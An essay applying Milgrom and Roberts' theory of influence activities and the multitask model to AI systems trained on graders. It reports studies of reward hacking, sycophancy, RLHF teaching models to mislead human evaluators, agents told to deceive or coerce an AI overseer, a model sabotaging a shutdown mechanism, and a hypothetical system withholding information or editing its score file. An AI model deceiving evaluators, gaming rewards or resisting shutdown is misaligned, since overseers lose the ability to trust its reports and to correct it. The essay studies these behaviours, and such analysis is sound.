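# Milgrom and Roberts' theory of influence activities and AI systems that optimize for their evaluators

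## How Milgrom and Roberts explain influence inside organizations

Influence activities are efforts that use time or other resources to change what a decision maker believes or decides, for the benefit of the person making the effort. Examples include an employee spending a week assembling the case for her own promotion and a division head lobbying headquarters for a bigger budget. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed a theory of this behaviour in the late 1980s. They argued that it follows from ordinary self-interest wherever somebody has discretion, the freedom to decide case by case instead of following a rule fixed in advance. It can therefore occur without bad character or bad management. The theory also explains why organizations adopt rigid rules that look wasteful from outside, such as promotion by seniority. Developers of artificial intelligence now train and select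 their systems using the judgments of people and programs that score them, and the theory may or may not describe what those systems learn to do.

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that the parts of an organization would slant the information they pass along to steer decisions, and that the recipients would make an "interpretive adjustment" for the slant. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, reads those remarks as a forerunner of Milgrom and Roberts. A shorter name for this adjustment is discounting, which means correcting a report for the reporter's expected attempt at influence. People keep lobbying even though discounting should make it fail, and much of the theory explains why.

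### Why employees lobby

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, assumes that even efficient employment contracts generally leave workers uncompensated for events and decisions that come after hiring, and that changing jobs is costly. Suppose a firm hires an accountant, and two years later her manager decides which office she will work in. She would have no reason to care if her contract made up the difference whenever such a decision went against her, and little reason if she could easily move to an equally good job. Employees usually have neither protection, so she does care, and if the manager has discretion, she will spend working hours trying to influence the decision.

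Milgrom's remedy is to limit discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what among the employees but otherwise matter little to the organization. A rule makes some decisions worse, but the loss is small when the outcome matters little to the organization. The rule also prevents lobbying, which is heaviest where employees have the most at stake.

Airline route assignments fit this description because flight attendants care a great deal about who gets which flight, while the airline mostly needs somebody on board. According to *How to build a better scheduling system for flight crews* (Star Tribune, 2019), American flight attendants bid for assignments in order of seniority, so they have little to lobby a supervisor about. The article also describes senior attendants claiming the most sought-after routes and selling them to junior colleagues for about $200 on average.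 The drawback, as these sales suggest, is that the seniority rule does not assign routes to the people who value them most.

### Promotions, credentials and three instruments

*An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1988) starts with an organization that needs facts only its members have. Those members have a personal stake in the decision, so they can gain by shaping the facts they gather and pass on. Milgrom and Roberts grant that this sometimes helps the organization, since a person making a case may turn up something useful. But it also leads to worse decisions and takes attention away from productive work.

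Milgrom and Roberts' main example is promotion. A candidate can spend her time on her current job or on building credentials that make her look right for the next one. The firm has trouble disregarding these credentials because they carry real information about who would do the higher job well.

Milgrom and Roberts give the organization three instruments against excessive influence:

- It can limit access to decision makers and participation in decisions.
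- It can change its decision criteria to favour people who perform well in productive work, for instance by giving past output more weight in promotions than pure talent-spotting would justify.
- It can offer direct financial incentives for spending time productively.

Milgrom and Roberts find that an efficiently designed organization uses financial incentives only as a last resort, after it has adjusted participation and criteria. A standard argument about small departures from an optimum makes at least part of this ordering plausible. If a promotion rule is already the best one for picking talent, tilting it slightly towards past output barely worsens the selection but immediately gives candidates a reason to get on with their jobs. An incentive payment, by contrast, may raise the firm's costs if the firm cannot recover it through a lower base wage.

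Milgrom and Roberts also saw that an organization can reduce how much its employees stand to gain or lose from its decisions. Their example, in a chapter for Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, is the Japanese firm of the time, which had lifetime employment for key decision makers, small wage differences within an age group and promotion largely by seniority. Such a firm could involve its employees widely in decisions because the outcomes had little effect on any one employee's pay or prospects, so employees had little reason to slant their advice.

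### What influence costs

In the 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts also explain that influence costs consist of the effort people spend on influence, the bad decisions that result, and the losses from measures to prevent influence.

Influence activities include more than lobbying. Employees also spend time working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Managers who worry about how their superiors will judge them may avoid a risky but profitable investment because a failure would look bad. These managers are changing a decision to suit their evaluators, even though they haven't tried to persuade anyone.

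Slanted reports lead to bad decisions when the decision maker cannot correct for the slant. Milgrom and Roberts think complete correction is sometimes possible, because someone who knows exactly what a reporter wants can allow for it and decide as well as before. Correction fails when the reporter's motives are unclear or the underlying information is too complicated. Their example is the United States Congress, which must rely on the military for the facts behind its spending requests. Rivalry between the services, career ambition and honest concern about national security all motivate these requests, and Congress cannot separate them. Even if it could, it would still have to guess what the military knows.

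Measures that prevent influence activities also cause losses. A firm that restricts communication will miss useful information, and a firm that promotes by seniority will sometimes promote the wrong person. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs because nobody would accept them if influence were not a problem. A firm in which no one lobbies may therefore still have heavy influence costs because of the rules that prevent lobbying. This makes the theory awkward to test, since much of what it predicts is that lobbying will be absent.

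Managers with authority may also take bribes, or interfere simply because managing is their job, but an organization can hope to reduce these problems by appointing better people. Influence costs remain even when the person in charge is honest and intelligent, because they arise from other people knowing that the decision is open.

### Why "just ignore it" fails

In the 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts agree that decision makers should ignore or punish attempts at influence wherever they can. However, a policy of doing so is usually not credible. In game theory terms, it is not subgame perfect, meaning that the person who announced it would rather do something else when the time comes to carry it out.

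In the promotion example, the firm wants everyone to work hard, so at the start of the year it announces that it will promote whoever produces most. By December, the promotion decision can no longer change how hard anyone worked, and the firm just wants the best person in the job. If one candidate has better training and credentials, the firm does better by breaking its word and promoting her. Employees can foresee this in January, so they build credentials all year, and the announcement doesn't make them work harder.

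Given what the firm knows by December, the credentials are its best guide, so it is reasonable to use them. The damage occurs because employees foresee that the firm will use good evidence when it has it. Under the theory, rules and barriers that make the firm unable to respond therefore work better than resolve, since merely intending not to respond helps very little.

### A worked example

In *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (2013), economist Michael Powell built a model that can be used to quantify the trade-off. In the model, two managers share a product's reputation. One wants the marketing to stress durability and the other wants it to stress novelty, but both want the product to sell. Neither knows what consumers prefer. A focus group will provide evidence, and the manager who does not control the campaign can spend time biasing that evidence,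 for example by rewording the questions.

In a version of the formal model reduced to a single decision, let *s* be the true state of the market. Before any evidence arrives, *s* has a normal distribution with mean zero and precision *h*. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high *h* means the managers already know a lot. The signal from the focus group equals *s* plus the influencer's effort plus random noise with precision *h*_ε. Each manager's ideal decision is *s* plus a personal bias, and Δ is the distance between the two managers' biases. A manager loses α/2 times the squared gap between the actual decision and the ideal one, so α measures how much the manager cares. Effort costs half its square. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last because lobbying displaces trivial work first and important work only later.

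The decision maker combines the signal with what she already believed, and gives the signal the weight φ = *h*_ε/(*h* + *h*_ε). One more unit of effort therefore moves her decision by φ. Each unit of movement is worth αΔ to the influencer at the margin, and the marginal cost of effort equals the effort itself. Setting gain equal to cost gives

effort = αΔφ.

People lobby harder when they care more, when they disagree more, and when the listener puts more weight on the evidence. The last effect is a little perverse, since it means a more reliable source of evidence attracts more tampering.

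The following example applies Powell's formulas to numbers that are not from his paper. Suppose α is 1 for both managers, *h* is 1, *h*_ε is 3, and Δ is 2. Then φ is 0.75, the influencer's effort is 1.5, and that effort costs 1.125.

The tampering doesn't change the decision, because the decision maker can do the same calculation and subtracts 1.5 from the signal. The influencer tampers anyway because she would still subtract 1.5 if he stopped. Her decision would then move a further 1.125 (0.75 times 1.5) away from what he wants. The average gap between the two would grow from 2 to 3.125, and his loss would rise by about 2.9, which is more than the 1.125 he would save by not tampering. This answers the puzzle about discounting, which removes the persuasion but not the incentive to tamper.

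The decision maker could instead ignore the signal altogether, which Powell calls a closed-door policy. She follows her own bias whether or not she listens, so the influencer's loss from their disagreement is the same in both cases. The managers together lose 0.25 from remaining uncertainty about the market if she listens and 1.0 if she ignores the signal, but ignoring it leaves the influencer no reason to make any effort.

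| | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer's effort | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Cost of that effort | 0.28 | 1.125 |
| Loss from uncertainty when listening | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Total when listening** | **0.53** | **1.375** |
| **Total when ignoring the signal** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Listening is clearly better when disagreement is mild, but once Δ exceeds about 1.63, the managers do better to ignore the evidence, even though it is good. Powell's appendix also lets the managers deliberately make the signal noisier. When Δ is 2, adding enough noise to reduce φ from 0.75 to 0.25 lowers the total to 0.875, which is better than listening fully or not at all.

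The same figures show the commitment problem. Suppose the managers agree on a closed door with Δ at 2, and the influencer believes it and makes no effort. The unused signal is now honest, and looking at it would cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.25, which would benefit both managers. But if the influencer expects the door to open at the last minute, he goes back to tampering, and the total returns to 1.375. Powell assumes that the managers can bind themselves, and suggests how real managers do it. Executives overload their schedules or put their offices far from the people who want their attention. Firms give decisions to stubborn sticklers for the rules, or make them too early, before the useful information arrives.

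Powell acknowledges that his model is a mild case in one respect. The decision maker fully discounts the influence, so it never makes the decision worse, and the whole loss is wasted effort. The model doesn't cover the Congress example, where no one can unscramble the information, or the possibility that a lobbyist has to find real facts to be credible. In the baseline model, the influencer also tilts the signal without knowing the true state of the market any better than the decision maker does.

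### Evidence from firms and from the laboratory

Field evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Powell cites a survey in which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturing firms on eighteen management practices and found that firms with "bad" practices performed worse. The natural explanation is that bad management hurts performance, but Powell offers another: firms with more internal conflict perform worse and also have more reason to adopt rigid practices, so forcing them to relax those practices would hurt performance further. Both explanations predict the same correlation, and Powell concedes that some managers may simply be making mistakes.

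A laboratory experiment can provide better evidence because the experimenter decides whether influence is possible. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) set up small computerized organizations, each with one manager and three employees. The employees could do a task that earned money for the organization, or browse the internet. In some sessions they could also inflate their performance as the manager saw it. They paid nothing to do this, but it took time they could have spent working or idling. In half of the conditions the manager chose how to divide the employees' share of the profits, and in the other half everyone received equal pay.

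Where managers had discretion over pay, production was significantly lower when employees could influence them. Much as the theory predicts, managers relied less on a performance measure that employees could manipulate, which weakened the incentive to work. Discretionary pay led to more production than equal pay when influence was impossible, but less when it was possible. This matches the theory's central prediction that a rule that wastes information is worth having only when employees can influence managers.

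Contrary to the theory, employees inflated their performance even under equal pay, when doing so could not earn them anything. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that some people want to look good for its own sake. Removing the payoff from a decision therefore did not remove all the influence, at least among people. The study used small groups in an artificial workplace, where the experimenters supplied ready-made means of influence, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how large it is in an actual firm.

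### AI systems trained by reward

Many AI systems now learn partly from reward, which means that a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An evaluator is any person, program or model whose judgment determines an AI system's reward, selection or deployment. A grader is an evaluator that scores outputs during training or testing, such as a human rater, a program that tests computer code, or a reward model, which is a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward hacking means scoring well without achieving what the designer wanted, as when a system asked to fix a program writes code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place. Sycophancy means telling evaluators or users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Some of this may fit Milgrom and Roberts's sense of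 influence less closely than it fits the multitask model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), in which rewarding measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones. Neither reward hacking nor sycophancy requires the system to have beliefs about its grader or a wish to sway it, because training can produce both by strengthening whatever scored well.

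## The case that AI systems trained on graders face the same incentive

A developer cannot write a reward that covers every situation an AI system will meet, just as an employer cannot write a contract that does so for an employee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, drew this parallel and concluded that developers should expect a gap between what they reward and what they want. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system collected them by circling the targets without finishing the race.

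Employees arrive with interests of their own, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the system's interests can still conflict with the designer's, even if it has no hidden goal, because it pursues the reward the designer actually specified. Where that reward differs from what the designer wants, each can do better by making the other worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system in this position "weakly strategic".

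Their economics comes mostly from contract theory. Extending the parallel to influence activities is a further step that depends on where the evaluator gets its information.

### What corresponds to what

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) consider influence inevitable partly because executives rely on reports, often from the employees whom a decision will affect. A grader can be worse off than an executive. If she scores an AI system's summary of a long document, she may know only what she reads in the summary about that document, so nearly all of her evidence comes from the system she is grading.

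The other elements of the theory then line up fairly easily. These correspondences extend both works and appear in neither.

| In the firm | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Employee | AI system |
| Promotion | Higher reward, or selection for deployment |
| Credentials | Outputs that look good |
| Superior with discretion | Evaluator |
| Working time spent on influence | Training and computation spent on looking good |

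Credentials are the most instructive case because a firm has good reason to use them. Similarly, clear, confident and well-referenced answers are more often right than vague ones, so it is sensible for a grader with limited time to favour them. Training then makes answers clearer, more confident and better referenced, whether or not it makes them more accurate. As with the firm that promises in January to ignore credentials, the problem arises because the evaluator uses the available evidence sensibly.

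Promotion has two counterparts in AI development, reward and selection. Reward repeatedly changes a system's behavior during training. Selection happens when a developer compares several finished versions and releases the one with the best evaluations. The developer may pick a version that happens to make a better impression than its accuracy deserves, even if none of the versions has learned anything about evaluators.

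In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive more precisely, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A person must observe a system's behaviour before judging it, so the arrows run from the behaviour to the person's state of mind, and from there to the feedback. A system that benefits from better feedback can therefore benefit from changing the person's state of mind. Ward and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it exists even in a single exchange. Their example is a content recommender that gets more "likes" by making its users more emotional. They add that it is unclear whether current systems manipulate anyone, since the diagram shows only that manipulation would get them better feedback.

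Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a possible case that is even closer to lobbying for a promotion. A robot that predicts its designer may rewrite its reward might withhold information so that the designer leaves the reward unchanged. The designer has a decision to make, the robot's current goal depends on it, and the robot holds the relevant information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected this only of systems more advanced than those of 2018.

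Hadfield later cautioned against moving too quickly from such parallels to predictions. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still compare reward specification to an incomplete contract, but they reject the idea that economists can apply their models of people to AI systems just by changing the labels. They point out that researchers know little about whether AI systems have stable preferences or how they update their beliefs.

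### Neglect, persuasion and tampering

Suppose a developer trains a system to summarize medical papers, and a rater scores the summaries for readability without checking the drug doses. The system could go wrong in three ways:

- **Neglect.** It writes readable summaries with careless doses, because nobody measures the doses.
- **Shaping beliefs.** It supports a wrong dose with an invented quotation, and the rater concludes that the dose is right.
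- **Tampering.** It gains access to the file that holds the scores and enters full marks for itself.

The multitask model covers neglect of work that isn't measured, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses that model to analyze reward hacking. Shaping the rater's beliefs is an influence activity in Milgrom and Roberts' sense.

The theory covers tampering that changes what someone believes. A system that alters a test result to mislead a developer resembles Powell's manager, who rewords the questions in a focus group. But if the system overwrites a number that only a training algorithm uses, nobody's beliefs change. That is more like an employee editing the payroll file, which a firm deals with by locking the file.

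The boundary matters because people often use "reward hacking" for all three. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists some older cases that involve only neglect. In one, researchers trained a system to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, but the summaries were barely readable. They would not have fooled anyone who read them. Wen and colleagues regard such failures as less harmful than misleading a human evaluator, because people who recognize a bad output can reject it.

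### Do evaluators reward flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it, and less positive feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers said they didn't think an answer was right and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

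These rates describe models that developers have long since replaced. The study still bears on the theory because Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in the evaluators' judgments. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked their preferred response. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

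Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. The persuasive falsehood scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. This may mean that the grader responded more to a well-made case than to flattery, which would fit the comparison with credentials. However, the falsehoods were unusually good because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

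Stronger optimization only sometimes produced more sycophancy, which suggests that graders don't simply reward it. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

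Later work has narrowed the claim further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, plus two others, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred slightly more validating responses on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user deserved it. The paper also cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets, and the other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships.

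So the incentive exists, but it is weaker and less consistent than the usual story of people training machines to flatter them implies. Agreeing with a user who is right also isn't an influence activity, just as an employee who backs her manager's good idea isn't lobbying.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The study by Wen and colleagues is a more direct test, because they measured what happened to the evaluators. They trained two small language models, of about seven billion parameters each, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score usually comes from a reward model. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

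Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows the change in their overall approval rate, and the share of wrong outputs they accepted as right.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
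|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved the outputs more often, although hardly more of them were correct. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable.

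Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of hurried human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the misleading answers, and it is the study's best evidence for the analogy.

The programming result combines neglect and influence. A program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, rather than by satisfying a person or a model of a person's preferences. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves. Training on it could easily lead a model to neglect harder cases, but the outputs also misled people. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, yet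 it passed every test the evaluator wrote. It was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to depend on those tests. A system can evidently come to mislead people through training that never involved persuading anyone.

Discounting had little chance to work in this study because the evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, so they had no reason to be more suspicious of the trained one. Powell's decision maker knows the influencer's incentives and discounts by the right amount. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were more like Congress with its military budgets, because they couldn't tell how much to correct. More time might have helped them. The study also doesn't establish how much the same training would lead larger models to mislead people.

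### Agents with orders to influence an overseer

AI systems now sometimes evaluate other AI systems. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built three settings in which one AI agent asks another, the overseer, for approval. The overseer reviews a business proposal that must comply with a data-protection policy, computer code with a security flaw, or a research report that must follow a plan registered in advance. Every request contained grounds for rejection.

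The researchers instructed the requesting agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without the instruction. Deception raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, persuasion by 18.9 and coercion by 5.7. Part of each increase comes from extra attempts, because an instructed agent could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision.

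These figures measure ability, so they don't show how often an agent would do such things unasked, which the analogy with self-interested employees requires. One result comes closer to measuring inclination. The instruction to persuade forbade fabrication, yet 57% of those conversations contained a claim that the documents contradicted, against 3.5% in the comparison runs. The pressure to win approval still came from the instruction, however. Refusals also varied, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to coerce in 95% of its runs.

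The overseers' reactions fit the theory fairly well. In 80% of the rejections that followed a threat, the overseer named the coercion, and in 77% it stated that the threat had no bearing on the assessment. Overseers had much more trouble with statements they couldn't check. In the code reviews, agents told to deceive often made claims about the software's deployment, such as which internet traffic would reach it. The agents had no way of knowing this, but the overseer repeated their claims as fact. An evaluator can discount obvious pressure, but that doesn't help when its only source for a fact is the party seeking approval.

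### When the score itself becomes doubtful

Evidence on tampering is harder to interpret, because a system that interferes with a safeguard may leave the scoring alone. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. Milgrom and Roberts' theory is about what decision makers believe, so it has no direct counterpart to disabling a control.

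A score can also be open to doubt even if nobody has tampered with it. Companies use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between pairs of answers, to evaluate, train and advertise their models. Wen and colleagues warn that a rise in such ratings may not reflect a real improvement. Developers could detect many older failures of this kind by reading a few outputs, but a model that has learned to mislead human raters may mislead developers too.

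Milgrom and Roberts would recognize the problem, since anyone choosing which model to release needs to know whether a model has improved or only become more convincing. Suspecting that ratings are inflated isn't enough to correct them, because a correction requires an estimate of how much of the rating comes from persuasiveness, and the ratings don't contain one. Wen and colleagues could separate improvement from persuasiveness because they had chosen tasks with known answers.

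Effort spent on influence is an influence cost even if it doesn't change anyone's decision. Powell cites the head of IBM's personal computer division, who regularly spent several days a week at headquarters on internal politics and approvals after IBM reduced the division's power in 1984. Similarly, if an AI system used computation to work out how its scorer behaves, that would be an influence cost whenever it displaced the work the developer wanted, whether or not the score changed.

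## The case that a different model fits AI better

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model can explain much of reward hacking without assuming that the AI system tries to change its evaluators' beliefs.

### Neglect without persuasion

Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce the model with a dispute about schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, critics expect them to drill the tested skills and take time away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The lessons will suffer even if nobody is fooled and the school board knows exactly what its pay scheme is doing to them.

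In the formal model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and putting more effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the others. The employer sees noisy measurements of some tasks and pays a wage that rises with those measurements. A stronger reward for measured work therefore draws effort away from unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job. They suggest this is why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary.

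In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang adapt the model to AI. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- Tools interact, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

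Wang and Huang derive from the first four that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, and that the designer will be worse off than if the system divided its effort ideally.

The proof guarantees some distortion, but it could be trivial or serious depending on λ, which is Wang and Huang's symbol for the share of the system's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The designer's own priorities drive the rest. Suppose the system that summarizes medical papers for a rater who scores only readability has 10 units of effort, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer cares equally about readability and correct doses, and the rater gives readability the same weight as the designer does. If λ is 0.5, the system behaves as if readability were worth 1 and correct doses 0.5. It spends 8 units on readability and 2 on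 doses, where the designer would want 5 on each, and total quality falls by about 5%. If λ is 0.9, doses get only 0.1 units and total quality falls by 23%. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no estimates.

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher could deny. It is hard to deny that quality has many dimensions or that evaluations miss some of them, but the resource axiom is less secure. Although computation is finite, stating a correct dose takes no more words than stating a wrong one, so accuracy and readability compete only if finding the correct dose takes extra work. The proof also goes beyond the third axiom by assuming that the system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum in which every unevaluated dimension has a reduced weight. Most of the conclusion follows from that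 assumption. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when effort on an evaluated dimension also improves an unevaluated one.

Wang and Huang's result about tools is weaker. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools at least 5,050, so a testing budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the dimensions. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound, but this doesn't follow from their model, in which distortion comes from evaluating some dimensions and not others. If nobody evaluated anything, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the system would divide its effort ideally, which is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's reason for paying a fixed wage. Falling coverage can therefore reduce the distortion as well as increase it.

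The multitask model can also describe sycophancy. In Wang and Huang's example, raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward overweights satisfaction and the system supplies too much of it. But the model assumes the raters' confusion and takes the evaluation as given, so it cannot explain why evaluators would become more confused as training goes on. To address this, Wang and Huang conjecture, but say they have not proved, that beyond some level of capability a system will spend resources on making its outputs harder to assess, which is very close to an influence activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for workers who manipulate accounting figures, and they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a state test. But in their model, pay follows a formula, and nobody has to form a judgment.

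Neglect makes wrong outputs more common, but it gives evaluators no particular reason to accept a larger share of them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted a much larger share of wrong answers to questions after the model was trained, which looks like influence. The programming result is ambiguous because nobody had rewarded readable code, so neglect of readability could have misled the evaluators as a side effect.

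### Habits instead of stakes

An employee lobbies because she anticipates a decision and has something to gain from it. An AI system may have no stake in anything. Training reinforces whatever behavior scored well in the past, which produces habits that require no foresight.

Economists usually reply that a model requires only that people behave as if they were pursuing a goal. Wang and Huang take this position about AI systems and point out that researchers can test it by varying a system's budget and the prices it faces, then checking whether its choices are consistent with maximizing anything. On this view, the theory of influence requires only behaviour that responds to reward. Wen and colleagues found such a response when they changed what they rewarded. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

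Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes ways to measure how AI agents respond to incentives when they keep their memory and identity over many tasks. He doesn't claim that agents have feelings or desires. His main measure, incentive elasticity, is the percentage change in the return on the resources an agent uses, divided by the percentage change in a quantity its owner controls, such as its budget or permissions. To estimate it, the owner changes that quantity for randomly selected tasks and holds everything else constant. Su also defines a gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false.

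Su tested part of this in 240 runs of two language models on 60 office-style tasks. Half of the prompts warned the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on showing success. The warning had no detectable effect on the success rate, which was 90.0% without it and 86.7% with it. The agents hardly ever claimed a success they hadn't achieved. When Su instead sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed a second attempt after a failure, every task succeeded.

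Su concludes that allocating resources works where persuasive wording doesn't, but the improvement isn't evidence that the agents responded to incentives. A stronger model with a second attempt would do better either way. Elasticity has the same weakness, since it will be high for anything that makes an agent more capable. The null result for the warning is more useful, because it suggests that telling a model it has a stake doesn't give it one. Even so, the agents had little room to improve on most of the tasks, and a program checked every answer, so they had nothing to gain from influence.

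A better test would be to tell a system that its evaluator has changed, without retraining it. An employee who hears that her new boss values punctuality starts arriving early, whereas a fixed habit would persist until further training removed it. But a habit can include adapting to the audience. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested praised a poem more when the user claimed to like it. The new evaluator would therefore need tastes that training is unlikely to have rewarded, such as a dislike of confident answers. If the system adapted at once, and did so more when approval mattered more, the comparison with an employee would be much stronger.

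### A rule that reads what the candidate wrote

In Milgrom and Roberts' theory, executives cannot credibly promise to ignore attempts to influence them. A reward model that stays fixed throughout training doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same rule every time. Yet AI systems often exploit fixed graders. The boat-racing system that circled to collect points did so without any evaluator to influence. If rigid rules protect firms against influence but don't protect developers against this kind of exploitation, developers may have a different problem from the one the theory describes.

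A fixed grader is a different kind of rule from promotion by seniority or Powell's closed door. Promotion by seniority works because an employee can't change the date she joined the firm, and the closed door works because the decision maker discards the evidence. A fixed grader commits the developer to responding in a set way to text that the system itself produced, like a manager who promises to give the focus group the same weight forever and never to correct for tampering. The developer then can't discount the text for tampering, and the system still has an incentive to tamper.

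Developers also keep a good deal of discretion outside the training run. Wang and Huang describe the usual routine as finding a hack, patching the reward model and repeating. They say new hacks tend to appear where developers weren't looking. Each patch depends on what developers happened to notice and dislike, and so does the choice of which version to release. A behaviour that developers mistake for quality survives both decisions through selection, without the system having to foresee them. This discretion makes the developer a closer match for Milgrom and Roberts' executive than the grader is. But this is an argument about how development works, and Wang and Huang don't measure how much these decisions matter.

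Rescoring the same outputs with a second grader would help separate the explanations. If a system has exploited a quirk in one fixed rule, its advantage should mostly disappear, as the boat's would if the new grader counted only finished races. If the outputs still score too well, and developers who read them are also too impressed, a fixed rule is not the main problem. The second grader would need to use different evidence, because two reward models trained on the same people's preferences are likely to share their mistakes.

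### Wasted effort or bad decisions

Powell's decision maker discounts influence correctly, so the only loss from it is wasted effort. An AI system may be able to produce persuasive text with almost no effort, and its evaluator may discount that text badly. Changing those two assumptions in the earlier example, with the managers' disagreement Δ still at 2, shows how the loss depends on them. These variations are not in Powell's paper.

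| | Influencer's effort | Cost of effort | Shift in the decision | Decision maker's loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discounting | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| No discounting | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| No discounting, effort at a tenth of the cost | 2.26 | 0.26 | 1.70 | 1.44 |

In the last row, the influencer gets 85% of what he wants with little effort, and most of the loss now comes from a bad decision.

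The best evidence that AI belongs in that row comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how far their opinions moved. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, an AI system also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

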